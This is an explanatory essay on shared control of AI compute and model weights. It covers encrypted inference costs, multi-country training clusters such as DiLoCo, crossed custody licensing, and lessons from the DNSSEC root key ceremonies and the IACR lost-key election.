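Almost all the published tests protect the user's question but leave the weights readable on the server. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement, as does a paper on a system called Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which states that it doesn't protect the weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest times so far. All three papers tested Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on a prompt of about 128 tokens. The times cover only processing the prompt, not generating the answer that follows.

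| Test | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | One H100 | 0.03 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | One H100 | 370 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Eight B200s | 43 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

On a single H100, the fastest system is still about 3,000 times slower than ordinary use. Encrypting the weights as well would widen the gap. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Encrypting the weights would also take more memory. In the format that homomorphic encryption requires, the readable weights of Llama-3-8B fill 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues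 compress them to about 1 terabyte by exploiting repeated patterns, but encrypting the weights would hide those patterns.

Chips built for homomorphic encryption may help. Intel demonstrated one, called Heracles, in February 2026. Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that it was up to 5,000 times faster than an Intel server processor at such work. In the live demonstration, a voter's check on her ballot took 14 microseconds instead of 15 milliseconds, which is about 1,000 times faster.

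The same report says encrypted computing can be tens of thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. If the slowdown is 10,000-fold and Heracles makes encrypted work 1,000 times faster, that work would still take ten times as long as ordinary work on a server processor. GPUs run Llama-3-8B about 50 times faster than server processors, so encrypted work on Heracles would be roughly 500 times slower than ordinary work on GPUs. Heracles also has 48 gigabytes of fast memory, and even the compressed weights of Llama-3-8B would need about 20 times that.

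### Who had the weights before they were locked

Encrypting the weights and splitting the key doesn't help if someone kept an unencrypted copy from training. Training software regularly saves the weights in case of a crash, and engineers need access to them to find faults. A company could encrypt the finished model in front of witnesses and still have last week's version on another drive. It would also have an honest reason to keep a copy, because if too many keyholders lost their shares of the key, nobody could decrypt a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

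The keyholders would have to create the key before training began, and the training system would have to encrypt every saved version with it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says enclaves could in principle protect a model from the start of training, but this would require bigger changes to the infrastructure and make faults harder to find. Pluralis's method also covers training, and it added 1.6% to the training time in tests on models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Neither approach has protected the training of a frontier model. For existing models, the other parties have to trust that the developer has deleted its copies.

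Outsiders can't impose the arrangement either. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 defences for AI services and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it.

### Rebuilding the model from its answers

Anyone who can query a locked model can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. None of the four methods prevents this, because all of them return answers. Dong and colleagues say that PUMA can't defend against attacks that use the model's output, and Jayashankar and colleagues exclude model theft from their aims. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a system designed to use a model inside an enclave to train another without exposing the first model's weights. A borrower could do the same without permission.

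The copy may be worse than the original, and training it takes chips and data. Whether that protects the keyholders depends on how much the thief can query the model. At PUMA's five minutes a token, one machine would need nine and a half years to produce a million tokens. An enclave that runs at nearly full speed lacks this protection, so it needs a query limit, like the borrower's budget. But a company serving a billion people already has a huge collection of its model's answers, and its leaders could train a private copy from them without asking the keyholders.

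### Approving one session at a time

Keyholders who agree to decrypt a model once may in effect be agreeing to every later use. If they release it into an enclave with no expiry date, the operator can run it indefinitely, for any purpose. If the parties use secure multi-party computation, or each hold a piece of the model, their machines must take part in generating every token, so a party can withdraw at any moment. With homomorphic encryption, the keyholders can refuse to decrypt the next answer.

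Short-lived session keys give enclaves some of this protection. When an enclave starts, it creates a new key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The keyholders check the report and use that key to encrypt their pieces of the unlocking value. The enclave combines the pieces and runs the model for, say, a day, then deletes the weights and its private key. Starting again requires a new key pair and new approvals, and messages recorded the previous day are useless. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a similar pattern for safety tests. An enclave creates a key tied to the software it started with, the developer encrypts a model with that key, and the enclave shuts down after preparing the model.

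The enclave also needs a reliable way to detect when the session ends. The machine's owner may control its clock, so a count of tokens or a regular message from the keyholders would be safer. The owner might also save the enclave's state at the start of the day and restore it whenever the allowance ran out. To prevent this, the hardware would need protection against cloning the enclave and a counter that nobody can turn back.

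A government that seized the building could then use the model until the session ended. One-hour sessions would give it less time than one-day sessions, but the keyholders would have to approve 24 times as many, and a brief network failure could interrupt the service. If the government extracted the weights before the session ended, the session key's expiry would not stop it from using the model.

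## One AI cluster split across several countries

Splitting an AI cluster between countries keeps part of the hardware out of reach of any one government's troops. This protection is weaker the more each part can do without the others, and engineers have spent several years making the parts less dependent on each other.

### Why training needed a single site

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one version of the model. Each chip processes some data and calculates how the weights should change, and the chips combine their results before the next step begins. A step can take less than a second, so the chips exchange data almost constantly. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), this requires links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers, with delays of a few microseconds.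 Over a home internet connection, a single exchange for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes.

The distance between sites adds a delay that no cable can remove. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal between sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes five milliseconds each way, roughly a thousand times longer than within a cluster at one site. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so one poor link delays the whole run.

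### How DiLoCo loosened the requirement

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which lets each site work alone for a while. A round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same full copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, often dozens or hundreds.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends the changes to a hub.
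4. The hub averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back.

Suppose one weight starts at 5, and four sites move it to 5.4, 5.2, 5.6 and 5.4. The average change is 0.4, so the simplest version of the method would set the weight to 5.4 at every site. DiLoCo also carries over some of the change from earlier rounds, which produces better models than plain averaging.

Sites that exchange updates every 30 steps instead of every step send a thirtieth as much data. They can reduce the data further by heavily rounding the numbers they send. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites and found that five bits per number were enough for a very small model. Reddy estimates that one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometre fibre could carry 158 billion such numbers a second. At that rate, a full update for a trillion-parameter model would take about six seconds.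 Nobody knows whether five bits would be enough for a model of that size, but the capacity of cables between countries is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

A newer version from Google also lets sites drop out. The original DiLoCo hub waits for every site, so one failure stops the run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the hub waits only for a minimum number of groups of chips, which was one out of eight in most of the tests. The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model while simulating the failures expected among 1.2 million chips. The chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also continue with fewer chips after failures, and the finished models scored about the same.

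This is good engineering, but it means that a split cluster can keep training without every country's consent. If a country withdraws in protest, the hub treats it like a broken machine and training continues. The partners could require an update from every site, though this would slow training. In a test with chips of different speeds, that setting reduced useful working time from 100% to 84%. But the required number of sites is only a setting in the hub's software, and a government that seized one site could start its own hub with that number set to one.

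### The largest run across distant sites

The largest documented training run over the ordinary internet, as of late 2026, appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens with volunteers who joined and left freely (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Their connections only needed to download at 500 megabits a second and upload at 110, speeds that many offices have. After every 20 minutes of training, the participants spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips worked 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, the chips worked about 82% of the time on a model one seventh the size.

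Covenant-72B scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster in 2023, but it is still far from the frontier. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 200 times less than the 10^26 limit in the metering example. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160 chips in total, far fewer than 32,000. AI companies may have trained larger models across their own sites over private fibre without publishing the details.

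Time spent waiting also understates how much splitting training across sites can harm a model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers, with only 6% of the time going to communication. After 20,000 steps, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 34.7, against 28.2 for the same model trained at one site. Google got better results with a 12-billion-parameter model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it was trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second and matched one trained in a single data centre.

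The penalty for splitting a cluster across a few large sites may be small. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates this penalty with a simulator and finds only trivial extra computation unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. According to the paper, nobody knows the exact overhead at frontier scale.

### Delay instead of a veto

Suppose four equal sites can finish a training run in 90 days. One site working alone would need about 360 days, or slightly less because it wouldn't have to wait for the others. A government that seized one site partway through the run wouldn't have to start over, because under DiLoCo each site has a full, recent copy of the model. Only the remaining work would take four times as long.

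| Share of the cluster seized | Seized on day 0 | Seized on day 45 | Seized on day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 days | 450 days | 100 days |
| 25% | 360 days | 180 days | 40 days |
| 50% | 180 days | 90 days | 20 days |
| 70% | 129 days | 64 days | 14 days |

Splitting the chips equally between countries matters a great deal, because if one country hosts 70% of them, its partners gain a delay of about five weeks at most. A government can also shorten the delay by moving in chips from elsewhere in the country.

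The delay still has some value. If the other three sites continue without the fourth, they finish in 120 days, long before the government that broke away. Their governments could use the time to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare defences, but they can't stop the seized site from finishing.

Once the model exists, splitting the cluster no longer delays a government that seizes one site. A cluster of 32,000 chips split equally among four sites has 8,000 at each. If one copy of the model needs 32 chips, a single site can run 250 copies, each serving many users or agents at once. The government would have a quarter of the AI workforce on the first day, which may be enough for a coup.

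### Crossed custody

The partners can turn the delay into a veto by ensuring that no site can work on its own. Each site's chips would need licences from keyholders in the other countries, and no site would store the full weights.

Suppose a cluster is split across four countries, A, B, C and D, and each site's licence must be signed by two of the three foreign keyholders. If A's government seizes the site in A, the chips there stop when their current licence expires, unless two of B, C and D sign a new one. With a one-week licence, A gets about 2% of the work needed for the 90-day run. A and B can't keep their sites running together, because each site would have only one foreign signature. Any three countries can license one another's sites and shut out the fourth.

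The 2-of-3 rule also protects the partners against retaliation. If A refuses to sign for anyone else after the seizure, C and D can still license the site in B. If each site needed all three foreign signatures, A could halt the whole cluster. All of this assumes that the chips enforce licences and that A's technicians can't quickly open and modify them.

Shared control of the weights is harder to arrange, because DiLoCo requires a full working copy at every site. The partners could use enclaves and split the decryption key among themselves, but each host government would have physical access to the machines in its country.

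The alternative is to give each site only some of the model's layers. In 2026, Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way, dividing it into seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, processed 500 billion tokens. They say that no participant ever had all the weights. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster, but it ran under much harsher conditions than linked government data centres would face. Long and colleagues also cite evidence that communication between stages takes up a smaller share of the work in larger models. However, Pluralis, the company behind the run, decided who could join and hosted the service that saved the model as it trained, and governments would have to divide those jobs too.

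If each of the four countries held one piece of the model, any of them could stop it from running by withholding that piece. The partners can avoid this by cutting the model into six pieces, one for each pair of countries, and giving each piece to the two countries outside that pair. The piece for A and B goes to C and D, for example. Any three countries together then have the whole model, while any two lack one piece. This matches the licence rule. But each country holds half the model, and two that conspired would have five sixths of it.

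Running a divided model is also slower. If each token has to pass round a ring of four sites 1,000 kilometres apart, the signal spends 20 milliseconds in the cables, which limits each conversation to 50 tokens a second. With sites 5,000 kilometres apart, the limit is 10 tokens a second. At that speed, 100,000 tokens of an agent's reasoning would take nearly three hours, counting only the time signals spend in the cables. The chips could serve other users in the meantime, so the cluster's total output would fall much less than its speed for any one user.

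### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Crossed custody would require states to keep equipment on one another's territory. Estonia already keeps equipment in a Luxembourg data centre to store copies of essential government records, so that the state can go on working if an attack or occupation cuts it off from its servers at home.

Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement in 2017 that gives Estonia's server rooms in Luxembourg protection similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and Luxembourg's courts and police may not search or seize the equipment. Luxembourg provides the building and its services.

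Under this arrangement, Estonia alone decides what runs on its servers, whereas joint control would require it to share that power. The immunity strengthens Estonia's power by keeping the host country out. A country with an AI cluster in such a building could run anything it liked. Immunity would also obstruct inspectors, unless the agreement gave them a right of entry.

Under a similar agreement, each partner in a shared system could still keep its keyholder's signing equipment in rooms that the host has no legal right to enter. That would make interference a clear breach of the agreement, but not physically difficult. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to monitor and run the machines. Estonia has legal sovereignty over its machines in Luxembourg and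 much of the operational sovereignty, but it still depends on a building and power supply in another country.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The US-backed AI campus in Abu Dhabi is much closer to frontier scale. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus under a new technology framework between the two governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads a group of American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42.

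The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. When the companies announced it in May 2025, they planned for G42 to build it and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. They still had to be commissioned, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 200 megawatts would power 100,000 chips, three times as many as in the whole cluster in the examples above.

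In its deal with the United States, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In return, it gets Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology. None of these terms requires both governments to approve a workload.

The Emirati and US governments depend on each other commercially and can each disrupt the campus, but neither has a technical veto over what the chips run. The Emirati government can cut the electricity, close the site or detain the staff. The US government can block new chips and spare parts, and can press OpenAI and Oracle to withdraw their software and engineers. But Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so if the Emirati government took over the site, it could use the chips already installed to run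 any model it had, including OpenAI's if the operators had left readable copies there. While American companies operate the cluster, they can use it without a signature from an Emirati keyholder.

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times reports that by September officials were considering spreading the later phases across the UAE and putting some facilities underground, although G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Using several sites would make the project harder to destroy but wouldn't divide control of it, because all the sites would be under the same government.

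### What the extra sites cost

Every site needs its own guards, inspectors, spare parts and trusted technicians, and gives attackers another target. If each site has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, four sites have a 19% chance of at least one. Under DiLoCo, one breach could expose the entire model, but if the model's layers were divided among the sites, the thief would get only the layers stored at that site.

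Agreeing on how to work together may take longer than connecting the machines. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pilots to Production* that three American nuclear-weapons laboratories jointly trained Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, using both Nvidia and AMD chips. From that project and four others, they conclude that such partnerships most often fail because of badly aligned incentives and poor coordination, including slow contracts and legal approvals. Each site also has to decide whether software from another institution is safe to run. Kotevska and colleagues favour having several reviewers sign each program and letting each site choose which reviewers to trust. The three laboratories belong to the same government, but rival states sharing a cluster would have to settle these questions by treaty.

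The host government also keeps control over electricity and people, regardless of the licence terms. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. No operator could replace that supply for long with its own generators. A host can also refuse visas to foreign technicians or arrest them. The partners can't easily move the lost work elsewhere because, as Cruzes points out, large training jobs can run only where enough power, cooling and network capacity already exist.

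The countries could build spare capacity in advance. For three sites to do the work of four, each would have to be a third larger. But a larger site would be more useful to anyone who seized it. Without enforceable licences, a government that seized one could finish the 90-day run in 270 days instead of 360.

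## The internet's root key: choosing who holds the keys

Crossed custody would need people in several countries to keep signing on schedule for years. Since 2010, a group of volunteers has done something similar for the key at the top of the internet's naming system. This is the best-documented working case of shared custody, because the operator publishes its rules, scripts and video recordings.

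The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org or .jp. DNS originally had no way to detect forged answers, so engineers added digital signatures. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, starts with one public key it already trusts. The matching private key, called the root key here, signs a second set of keys, which sign the root zone every day (Kolkman, 2015, *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*). Resolvers can then use the signed root zone to check the keys of .org, .jp and the rest. Someone with the root key could forge convincing answers for names under any of these endings, but would also have to get the forgeries to the resolvers.

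Two American organisations run the system. PTI, an affiliate of ICANN (the nonprofit that coordinates domain names), manages the root key and publishes its documents under the name IANA. The company Verisign holds the keys for daily use. Nobody who helps control one organisation's keys may help control the other's.

### One ceremony, step by step

PTI held its 62nd signing ceremony in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists the tasks as signing Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year and destroying two old hardware security modules. These modules are sealed computers that store a key and sign with it without releasing it.

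Preparation starts a month or two before each ceremony, when Verisign sends a file of the public keys it wants signed. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the file covers the next quarter in nine slots of about ten days each. On the day, the participants have to pass through several barriers, which PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out:

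1. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers, each from a different pair, open the safes that contain the modules and a set of deposit boxes.
3. Three crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside PTI, open their deposit boxes with their own metal keys. Each box contains credentials, such as a smart card, in a tamper-evident bag.
4. The officers insert their cards into a module one at a time, which activates the root key.
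5. The module signs Verisign's keys. Enough officers to meet the quorum must stay in the room for as long as the key is active.

In August the module signed four sets of keys, starting about five minutes apart. According to the logs, one set was for the planned move to a new root key, and the others were for extending the current stage or backing out. PTI could therefore postpone or reverse the change without calling everyone together again.

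IANA streamed the ceremony and published the script, an annotated copy, the equipment's logs and footage from three cameras. It also published the signing computer's operating system with a digital fingerprint, so that anyone can examine the software. An outside firm audits the operation every year. Kolkman (2017), one of the seven officers for the other facility, in Culpeper, Virginia, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*.

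### Three of seven to sign, five of seven to recover

Routine signing needs three of the seven crypto officers assigned to the facility. With the four staff members, that makes at least seven people in four roles. If both facilities lost their working modules, PTI would turn to seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders. They keep their cards in different parts of the world, and any five of them can unlock the encrypted backups of the root key. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

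The higher threshold makes sense for recovery because PTI may never need the backups, whereas signing happens four times a year and has to go ahead even if a few people are ill. If too many shares also disappeared, PTI could create a new root key, but the world's resolvers would need to be updated urgently.

PTI says that if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude is below one in a million. Most of that protection comes from the staff. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%. The overall chance is much lower only because the group also needs four dishonest staff members: an administrator, a witness and two safe controllers. But all the staff in these roles work for PTI or ICANN, so a single order from management could reach them all.

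The officers also hold less than the word "keyholder" suggests. Each module contains the whole root key, so the key is not split among the officers as in a threshold signature. Their cards activate the modules but stay in PTI's building, and each officer takes home only a metal key to a box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires each facility to store everything needed to activate its modules, and publishes the PIN used for every card, 11223344.

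### The failed lock and the pandemic

In February 2020 the lock on a safe in El Segundo failed. A locksmith drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place a few days late. The delay didn't disrupt the internet, because Verisign has at least 33 days of signatures in hand when a ceremony is due. The episode also showed that a missing key does little to stop someone who controls the building, since they can have the safe drilled open.

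Weeks later the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. According to *Signing the root in public*, from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, nobody had imagined a virus would trigger the emergency plan. Several officers sent their deposit-box keys to PTI's staff and watched the April ceremony by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three. PTI had changed its policy that month to permit this, on condition that it held back the later signatures until they were within 180 days of expiry. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that officers still attended remotely in 2021 and that normal ceremonies resumed in 2022.

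This kept the system running, but for one afternoon staff held the keys to both the safes and the boxes, and the outside officers could do no more than watch and object over a video link. PTI's rules allow such departures from procedure in a disaster if its own management agrees to them and documents them. In an AI scheme, an emergency override could become a way for one actor to take control, so some of the outside keyholders should have to agree that the emergency exists.

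AI keyholders may not be able to stockpile approvals either. The nonces in Petrie's design prevent them from signing nine months of licences in advance, so if a pandemic or a broken safe interrupted signing, chips would begin to stop as soon as their current licences ran out.

### Replacing the root key in October 2026

ICANN has changed the root key twice. It planned the first change for October 2017, then delayed it by a year because signals from resolvers suggested that some did not yet have the new key. That change caused few problems. The second was supposed to follow about three years later, but the pandemic delayed it. PTI then had to abandon a key it had generated in 2023 because the manufacturer no longer supported the modules that stored it. PTI bought modules from another supplier and generated the current key in 2024.

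PTI published the new public key, signed with the old one, in January 2025. Most resolvers add a new key automatically once they have seen it for 30 days. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one. But those resolvers are only a sample, and two days before the switch Huston (2026), in *Rolling the root key*, was still asking how many resolvers were ready.

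The switch happened on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan and that it was investigating reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures. One administrator reported that mail had stopped moving on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and the owner of an ASUS router found that it had only the old key. PTI is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

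A smooth replacement takes about two and a half years from generating the new key to revoking the old one. Replacement is possible only because resolvers keep their trusted key in software. ICANN plans to generate another key in 2027, using ECDSA, and to retire the present type of key in 2029. The need to replace keys is a strong reason to let AI chips accept a new key if enough holders of the old one sign it, instead of wiring one in permanently.

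### How PTI chooses its volunteers

There are 14 crypto officers and seven recovery key share holders. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* sets out the terms on which they serve.

The first requirement for representatives is independence, so nobody from PTI, ICANN or Verisign can serve. Candidates must also pass a background check. But PTI, the organisation they observe, chooses them from the applicants, keeps its discussions private, and may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year. That seems tolerable for a technical service with a good record. For AI compute, each keyholder should come from a body that appoints its own representative, so that the operator can't fill the committee with friends.

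PTI seeks "the broadest cultural and geographic diversity" consistent with its other criteria, but the criteria don't limit how many officers may come from one country. Officers have no fixed term. PTI can retire them after five years, normally replacing no more than one at each ceremony so that experienced people remain. Officers who resign must stay on until a successor takes over, and about ten vetted candidates wait in reserve. By January 2014, only one of the original 21 officers had resigned, according to ICANN's *Root KSK TCR Review* (2014).

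The keyholders are unpaid, although PTI offers flights, accommodation and a stipend to those who ask. Volunteers can spare one or two afternoons a year, but reviewing AI workloads would be a full-time job for a team of paid engineers. If the operator paid the keyholders directly, it could threaten to stop, so a levy on all large operators, fixed for several years, would be safer.

IANA publishes each volunteer's name and country of residence, although *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) calls them a "secret group". Publishing the names lets colleagues and journalists ask the volunteers what they saw. It also helps blackmailers find them, a risk that would grow with the value of what they guard. AI keyholders could publish the names of their institutions and senior officials, but not those of the employees who operate the signing equipment.

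### International keyholders, American buildings

Both facilities, PTI and Verisign are all in the United States, which is the most serious gap in the arrangement for distributed control. A US court could order PTI to hand over equipment, and federal agents could enter either building and find the modules, cards and boxes together. The government could also refuse entry to foreign officers, whom IANA expects to have their travel documents ready for a ceremony at short notice.

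The recovery cards held abroad wouldn't help the other countries, because the cards decrypt backups that must stay inside the two facilities. Five loyal share holders meeting in Geneva would have no backup to decrypt.

Other countries have a remedy outside the ceremony. Resolver operators decide which public key to trust, so if they learned that a government had seized the root key, they could install a different one. PTI plans to publish an emergency key within 48 hours. A mass switch would be chaotic, and countries might disagree about whose key to adopt, but the stolen key would lose its value as resolvers dropped it.

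AI chips are different because a government that seized a cluster and the means to license it would have the computing power even if the rest of the world rejected its signatures. The signing equipment and the keyholders therefore both have to be abroad. Threshold signatures would let keyholders sign from their own countries, but they could no longer watch each other in person.

### Who could hold keys to AI compute

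Several institutions could join the regulators and auditors that Sastry and colleagues suggested, and each has a different weakness. The ratings below are judgements and would vary a good deal between countries.

| Keyholder | Independence | Competence | Speed | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | High, unless allied with the host | High in a few countries | Slow on political questions | Trade and military threats |
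| Domestic regulators | Depends on who can dismiss the head | Good if they can pay engineers | Days or weeks | Budget cuts, dismissal |
| Courts | High where judges have secure posts | Low without expert advice | Hours for urgent orders, months for disputes | Governments may defy them or replace judges |
| Rival companies | Opposed interests, but often the same government | Very high | Fast | Contracts, permits, export rules |
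| Auditors | Low if the operator pays | High | Fast | Loss of clients |
| Elected bodies | Low if the leader's party has a majority | Low | Slow | Party discipline |
| Citizens chosen by lot | High before selection | Low without advice | Weeks to assemble and brief | Threats once names are known |

Rival companies look like attractive keyholders because they understand the workloads and have a motive to object. But that motive could also lead them to object to a safe model that would take their customers. Requiring written reasons for refusals and preventing any single company from blocking a request would make this risk more tolerable. Rivals could also collude, for example if three leading developers approved everything for one another and nothing for a newcomer, using the safety process to run a cartel.

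An elected body does little to restrain a leader who controls its majority. Giving the opposition a separate key would be better, because the opposition has the most to lose from a coup. It would need its own technical staff, and the key would have to change hands after elections.

Courts and citizen panels suit rare decisions better than weekly renewals. A judge can sign an urgent search warrant at night, but deciding whether a company needs 50,000 more chips takes evidence from both sides. If a panel is drawn by lot, nobody can bribe its members years ahead, because nobody knows who they will be. But whoever runs the draw and briefs the panel would have a lot of influence over it.

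Mixing different kinds of domestic institution gives little protection against a president willing to threaten all of them. Under a 4-of-7 rule, a cap of three keyholders per country would stop any one government from approving or blocking a workload through its own institutions. PTI's rules have no similar cap. Such a cap would probably do more for independence than any amount of background checking, though two governments could still act together.

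### Knowing what they are signing

In 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit even though a transfer needed several people's approval. The authorised signers followed that rule, but the transaction they approved was not what it appeared to be. The thieves didn't have to win over any of them, and more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same misleading information.

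Root key officers face a milder version of this problem. Their cards switch the module on, but they can't see inside it while it signs, so they depend on the published script and software, and on checks that the file came from Verisign. PTI's policy allows the root key to sign only one kind of message, a short list of public keys, so anything else would stand out. This is why IANA can say technical knowledge isn't the main factor in choosing representatives.

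AI keyholders would have a harder job. Anyone can judge whether a request for 5,000 chips until Friday is reasonable, but no one can tell what a program does by reading its fingerprint. Each keyholder would need engineers who could inspect the source code, build the program themselves and confirm that the fingerprint matched. Each would also need a signing device that displayed the request independently of the operator's software. The keyholders should buy these devices from different suppliers so that one compromised product couldn't show them all a false request.

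The keyholders could insist on licences with a few fixed fields, and program their devices to reject anything longer. They would also have to keep the number of requests low enough for people to read them, because a committee that received 300 a day would soon be signing whatever its software recommended. PTI's officers, by comparison, approve a handful of files in an afternoon.

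## The cryptographers' lost key: when one keyholder can stop everything

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic body for cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its own election because one of three trustees, Moti Yung, had lost his private key. Members had spent a month voting for seven posts through Helios, an online system that encrypts every ballot. Each trustee held one key, and decrypting the result required all three.

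The IACR had chosen this rule to stop any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or determine the outcome, according to its notice, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. The rule also meant that an honest mistake could not be repaired.

The IACR started a new election at once. heise online's *WTF* reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and that the association promised a written procedure for handling keys and a 2-of-3 rule for decrypting results. Commenters on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. One recommended a 3-of-5 rule instead.

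An election can be rerun, but chips with the embedded off-switch would stop working permanently if someone destroyed every copy of the keys they need to run. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft, which would help with a loss too.

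### Loss, objection and extortion

A keyholder may fail to sign because the key is lost, as in the IACR's case, or because they think the workload is dangerous. They may also have no objection to the workload but want something in return for signing, such as money, chips or a trade deal.

A chip can't distinguish these cases, because a signature is missing in each. People may not be able to either. The Helios election page showed whose key was missing but not why, and a government that didn't want to explain a refusal could say it had lost its key.

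Backups and spare keyholders solve the problem of lost keys fairly easily. They don't override a keyholder who objects in good faith, and they shouldn't, because objecting to dangerous workloads is the keyholders' job. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives some legitimate grounds for refusing to renew a licence: current levels of risk, the user's legal status and compliance with safety protocols. Requiring keyholders to give written reasons from a list like that would make extortion harder to disguise, but a government with good lawyers could probably still find a safety reason to justify almost any refusal.

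A keyholder can extort the other parties when refusing to sign hurts them more than it hurts the keyholder. To make extortion less profitable, designers have to change what the chips do when a signature is missing.

### FlexHEG's rules for changing the rules

The most detailed proposal for AI chips is in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the ARIA study of FlexHEG, the sealed unit that checks a chip's workloads. In this scheme the keyholders, called approvers, sign the rules that all the chips enforce, such as a limit on training runs. The approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs. The basic version has three parts:

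1. Every approver must sign a new set of rules before the chips will accept it.
2. Each set of rules expires, for example after three months. A chip whose rules have expired locks until its owner installs a newer set.
3. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current rules.

Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others. If a supermajority could change the rules, it could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or force the leading country to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, or on enough votes to block changes on their own. Smaller states could share one approver's key.

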